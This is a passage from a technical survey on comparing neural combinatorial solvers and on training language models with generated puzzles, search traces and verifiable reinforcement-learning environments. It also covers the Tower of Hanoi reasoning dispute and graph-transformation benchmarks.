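Solvers can trade time for quality, so a fair test compares them at equal running times, preferably over a range of times. Equal hardware is harder to arrange, because networks need graphics processors while programs such as KaMIS and LKH-3 run on ordinary processors. One solution would be to compare the cost of the computation. Training time also matters, but the times reported for ResizeCO exclude it. A network that takes 96 hours to train and saves one minute per instance recovers its training time only after 5,760 instances.

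The result can depend heavily on which solver is used for comparison. On the larger timetables, SCONE was over 100 times faster than integer programming but only about 14 times faster than ACE. Both the neural and classical methods also need careful tuning. Schuetz and colleagues narrowed their gap by changing a layer type and one setting. Wu and colleagues mostly used default settings and acknowledge that more tuning might have helped one of the methods they tested.

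Test instances must be hard enough to separate good methods from simple ones. Wu and colleagues also used graphs from Reddit discussions, on which the greedy rule did as well as any other method. Pellizzoni and Weber tested SCONE on graphs that compilers use to assign variables to a processor's registers. SCONE solved all of them, but a simple colouring rule from 1979 solved 99%.

Random graphs can be made hard to solve, but they lack features of real ones, such as the few highly connected nodes in a social network. Wu and colleagues found few real collections that were both difficult and large enough for training. A practical compromise is to train on synthetic instances and test on real ones, as ResizeCO and SCONE did, because even a handful of real instances can reveal a weakness that tests on random ones would miss.

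## Training language models on generated puzzles and written-out steps

When a transformer writes intermediate results before its answer, each new token becomes part of the input and the network runs all its layers again. A six-layer network that writes 100 tokens before its answer can therefore carry out about 600 layers of computation in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem in P if it writes polynomially many tokens.

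Written steps can also make a problem easier to learn, because each step may depend on only a few earlier tokens even when the final answer depends on the whole input.

### Telling one ring from two

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a version of the ring problem, in which the model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. Each graph is either two rings of n nodes, with one of the given nodes in each, or one ring of 2n nodes, with the given nodes n edges apart. Every node has two neighbours, so node degrees don't help the model find the answer. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, by contrast, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, apparently by using degrees.

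The ring problem became much harder as n grew. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn it for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps of 512 new graphs each, or 51 million graphs in all. Larger networks, with 25 and 85 million parameters, also needed sharply more training as n increased. Having too few layers is probably not the reason, since three rounds of doubling are enough to cover seven edges.

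Abbe and colleagues explain the difficulty with a measure they call the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token appears, gives usable information about the answer. For the ring problem it is at least n. Fewer than n edges cannot close a ring of n nodes or join two nodes n edges apart, so they look the same whichever answer is correct. A network that combines so few edges therefore does no better than guessing, and training has no partial success to build on.

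They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on a variant with either one ring or three, under technical assumptions about the network and the training method.

This is compatible with the results of Saparov and colleagues, whose networks learned searches of up to 20 steps without writing anything down. Their balanced training set contained searches of every length, so a network could make progress on the short ones first, whereas every search in the ring problem and the original path-star task has the same length.

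### Which steps help

The researcher has to supply useful steps, because letting a network write before it answers is not enough on its own. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to networks that can write anything before answering but receive a training signal only for the final answer.

For the ring problem, the network was trained to walk along the edges from the first node. Suppose the edges are 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, 4→5, 5→6 and 6→4, and the question is whether nodes 1 and 5 are connected. The network writes 1, 2, 3, 1 and then "no", because the walk has returned to its start without reaching node 5. It only has to look up one edge to find each next node. The globality degree falls to 3 for rings of any size, and a transformer trained this way learned the task easily.

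However, the network had learned to take a fixed number of steps. In a test with 40-node graphs, the network trained on 10-step walks had perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on 20-step walks.

Abbe and colleagues fixed this by hiding all the earlier steps except the latest one and renumbering the positions, so that every step looks like the first. With this format, which they call an inductive scratchpad, the network generalised to the longer walks. With similar formats, networks trained on 30-bit parity generalised to 50 or 55 bits, and networks trained on 10-digit addition generalised to 20 digits. Another format extended addition from 4 digits to 26, but required a less natural way of writing the numbers.

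As with the looped network of Ito and colleagues, the researchers supplied part of the method by deciding what each step should record and what the network should forget. Even when Saparov and colleagues trained networks on individual steps of a search, the networks had more trouble with larger graphs.

### Training on search traces

For many problems, an existing algorithm can produce the steps. *Beyond A\** (2024), the paper that introduced Searchformer, used the A-star algorithm to make training data from mazes. A-star keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, then explores the cell with the lowest total next. The program prints a line whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. Each training example contains a maze, the printed trace and the shortest path.

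Models trained on these traces were more accurate than much larger models trained only on the paths. The gap was widest with 100,000 training examples or fewer. With enough data, the models trained on paths matched the worst of the models trained on traces, so part of the benefit was learning from fewer examples. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models trained on traces wrote thousands of tokens without a mistake. Stream of Search, another 2024 project, applied the idea to an arithmetic puzzle and included the dead ends of each search in the training data.

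### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models solve mazes by carrying out the search they write. Each maze in the training data came with a trace from a different maze, which had the right format but no connection to the problem. Each example still ended with the correct path for its own maze.

The networks had about 380 million parameters and trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Wilson's algorithm generated the training mazes, which have no loops. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which the network wrote a valid path to the goal.

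| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal's algorithm, no loops | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first search, no loops | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Random walk, loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls, loops | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones. When the training mazes had random walls, swapped traces worked much better, giving 89.1% accuracy on new random-wall mazes compared with 56.2% for correct traces. Training on a mix of the two worked less well than training mostly on one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) makes the same argument.

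If a network writes out a search of the wrong maze, its answer cannot come from that search. The network may use the extra tokens as working space, like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for connectivity. Learning to predict the traces might also teach it about grids and paths in general. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations because it did not test blank tokens.

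The networks trained on correct traces usually did write out a real search. On new mazes from Wilson's algorithm, 97.7% of their correct answers came with a completely valid trace. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the figure was 51.8% on mazes that needed longer traces than any in training. Those traces may be better than the figure suggests, because one wrong operation makes a trace invalid, and a trace of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations.

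Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. After further training that rewarded only correct paths, the accuracy of the network trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These findings are a good reason not to treat a model's written steps as a record of how it reached its answer, but they do not show that the steps never matter. A more direct test would be to change one step and check whether the answer changes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning the pretrained model Qwen3-8B, but warn that its unknown earlier training could have affected the results.

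### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning needs no example traces because a verifier scores the model's final answers to each generated puzzle. Researchers call the combination of generator, question template and verifier an environment.

The usual method compares the score of each of the model's attempts at a puzzle with the average score, as ResizeCO does with routes. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The puzzles therefore have to be hard enough that the model solves them on only some attempts.

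*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 problem generators with adjustable difficulty, covering algebra, graphs, logic, games and other subjects. In a graph task, for example, the user can set the number of nodes. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 environments that adjust their own difficulty. Each one starts at its easiest level. When the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the hardest level in use, the environment adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest.

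Several of these environments use backward generation, including one for integration and one for Sudoku, which fills in a grid and then hides some cells. The verifier accepts any valid solution, so the environment needs no solver.

Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed difficulty ranges on sorting and multiplication. With only the two easiest levels, the model soon solved everything and stopped improving. With levels from 0 to 100, most puzzles were too hard to be useful. When they trained on 256 environments together, the hardest level reached after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single difficulty setting would have suited them all.

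### From one puzzle to another

Training on a puzzle usually improves performance on that puzzle, but the effect on other puzzles depends on how varied the training is. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), a study of models that process images, reports that training on one kind of picture puzzle, such as reassembling a jigsaw, did not help with the other kinds and sometimes made the model worse at them. Training on a mixture improved performance on every kind tested, but the mixture included all of those kinds.

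Zeng and colleagues used a stricter test, with 2,500 problems from 50 environments that they had kept out of training. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and every model's accuracy on the unseen environments rose with each increase. One environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from variety, not the amount of data. However, the same team designed the training and test environments, so they probably share a style.

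Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on one category of task at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, but training on logic slightly lowered its games score. Some of these gains may come from better formatting, since the reward included a bonus for the correct answer format and the initial 0.8% in geometry may have had causes other than poor geometry skills.

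### From puzzles to mathematics

The gains on ordinary mathematics vary widely. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained language models on generated mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained half a percentage point, less than the margin of error.

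Comparing a puzzle-trained model with the same model before training can be misleading, because almost any reinforcement learning may raise its scores. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several kinds of prompt and reward. Its score on a 500-problem version of MATH rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0% in every case. Training on ordinary chat, with no reference answers, gave 79.2%, while training on mathematics gave 79.8%. A gain of several points after puzzle training is therefore weak evidence that the puzzles taught anything specific. It is more useful to compare puzzle training with the same amount of reinforcement learning on other data.

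Zeng and colleagues made two such comparisons. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning. Another 1,100 hours on their 400 environments raised its average score over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 hours on the original data raised it by 0.49 points. This comparison favours the new environments partly because the model had already stopped improving on the original data.

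The second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers took another small model, with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning, and trained it in the same way on either their environments or DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems that cost roughly $138,000 to build. Training on the environments led to scores about two points higher on average, though scores were about equal on AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

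Later work tries to get more from existing generators by combining them. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, chain environments together when the output of one can serve as the input of the next. For example, a puzzle that produces a list can feed one that sorts a list. In one version, the model must compute every result in the chain, and its score is the fraction it gets right before its first mistake. In others, it is given the first input and the final output and must either work out the order of the operations or choose the right ones from a set that includes decoys.

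They trained each model on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, with the environments either chained or used individually. The table shows the scores.

| Model and test | Before | Single | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, average of six benchmarks | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| The same model, AIME | 58.5 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| The same model, programming | 47.2 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
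| Qwen3-14B, average of six benchmarks | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Single puzzles barely helped the first model, so most of its gain came from training on chained puzzles. This may not be due to the chaining itself, because chained puzzles are also longer and harder, and training on the same number of them can take more computation. A control with single puzzles of matching difficulty would show whether the chaining itself matters.

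Another way to get more variety is to have language models write the environments. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReSyn* and reported a 27% relative improvement on a difficult reasoning benchmark for a 7-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues had found that automatically written environments needed human checking, because the questions could be ambiguous and the verifiers unreliable.

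### Puzzle training without mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, left mathematics out of the additional training and used four logic puzzles, including Bridges, in which the player connects islands. Their starting model, OLMo3-7B, solved almost no puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reward. They therefore began by training it on correct solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

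The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The model made 32 attempts at each one, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The starting model solved 16%. Training on the written puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 29%.

The researchers then classified passages in the model's written work to see what had changed. Reinforcement learning had doubled the length of unbroken stretches of calculating and checking. But the model made tentative guesses 70% less often and abandoned a line of work 80% less often. The researchers added a bonus for correct solutions that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write. This partly restored the lost behaviour and raised the score to 36%.

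This is the best evidence of transfer among these studies, because the extra training contained no mathematics and each stage has its own comparison. Still, each step in the sequence is a difference of only six or seven problems. The first stage also trained the model to copy a stronger model's writing, which may have taught it habits that the puzzles alone would not have. All of the model's mathematical knowledge came from its earlier training. A user who does not know the answer cannot easily tell which of 32 attempts is right.

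The puzzle training also helped on puzzles larger than those in training, including Bridges on an 8 × 8 grid. But in the shortest-path study by Tong and colleagues, reinforcement learning on short paths did no better on longer paths than the best supervised training.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The player can do this by moving the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moving the largest disc to the target peg, and then moving the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five discs need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

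In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to language models trained to write long chains of reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Claude was almost perfect with five discs, but the models began to fail at around eight, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

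*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objects that the test did not separate reasoning from output length. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a solution for 15 discs would need about 330,000, while the models could write at most 64,000. Some models gave the pattern and stopped, writing that the full list would be too long. In another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, the larger instances had no solution, but the scoring still counted them as failures.

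Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle. They did so with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials.

The reply is right about the river puzzle and the largest towers, but a token limit cannot explain the failures at eight or nine discs. Eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped before they had to. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar test in which no answer reached the token limit, and concludes that such limits were not the main problem.

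Small error rates explain part of the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve the puzzle with ten discs 36% of the time and with 15 discs almost never. To have an even chance with 15 discs, it would have to average no more than one mistake in about 47,000 moves. But small error rates do not explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, when it made more than 100 correct moves with ten.

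The results suggest that the models had learned the algorithm but could not reliably carry it out by writing out the steps. This would explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference and why asking for a program did. The results are weak evidence of whether the models could have devised the algorithm, since it is a standard textbook exercise and was surely in their training data.

Newer models get further but still appear to have a limit. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi puzzles unaided and 91% as part of a system built around a formal planning language. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance still collapsed sharply on long puzzles in tests that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

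Splitting a puzzle into single moves can let language models solve much longer ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. The system generates one move at a time and chooses each by a vote among several model calls. Each call receives only the current state, much like a step in an inductive scratchpad.

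### Generated graph tasks

The Tower of Hanoi has only one instance of each size, and its solution is widely published. Generated graphs avoid both problems. *GraphARC* (Peltonen, Rønberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two or three examples of a graph before and after a change, such as removing every node of degree 3. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new graph, written as text, and its answer has to match the correct graph exactly. There are 21 kinds of change.

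On graphs of up to 15 nodes, GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, o4-mini 87% and o1-mini 58%. In a second test on ten of the rules, the example graphs always had ten nodes while the new graph had up to 250. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 10 nodes | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88 | 54 | 45 | 34 | 18 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 79 | 82 | 64 | 41 |
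| o4-mini | 100 | 96 | 89 | 80 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 | 91 |

Much of the decline seems to come from the amount of bookkeeping. One rule adds a node and joins it to all the others. This requires no search, yet average accuracy fell from 100% at ten nodes to 53% at 250. Accuracy was higher, at 81%, for colouring the path between two nodes of a tree. The hardest rules were those about nodes of a certain degree, where average accuracy fell as low as 25%.

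GPT-5 sometimes inferred the wrong rule, such as removing nodes of degree 3 or more, although the examples included a node of degree 4 that was not removed. In other cases its answer was right but in a format that the scoring program could not read.

Peltonen and colleagues also asked questions about single properties, such as the number of edges. Qwen3-8B answered 72% of these correctly but produced only 31% of the full graphs correctly. The researchers interpret this as a gap between understanding a change and carrying it out. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a model can guess the answers to some yes-or-no questions, while one wrong edge makes a whole graph incorrect.

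The models got these scores by writing the new graph themselves, without running code. A model that could run code would still have to infer the rule, but a short program could then apply it to 250 nodes as reliably as to ten. Code should therefore remove most of the decline with size, but not the errors from inferring the wrong rule. The strongest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the scores probably understate what models could do by the end of 2026.

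### Devising an algorithm

How accurately a model carries out an algorithm step by step is a poor guide to whether it can invent one. A recent example involves minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges that connect all the nodes of a graph with the lowest total weight. Computing them is one of the tasks in the CLRS benchmark.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm for this problem that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, calling them "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

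Unlike the program for the Tower of Hanoi, this algorithm was not something the model could recall. Finding it was also a different task from processing a large graph. A proof of correctness covers graphs of every size, so its length does not grow with the number of nodes, while a hand calculation gets longer with every edge, and each added step is another chance for error. Finding the algorithm therefore does not show how large a graph the same model could process unaided. It also does not show how much generated puzzles contributed to the model's training.
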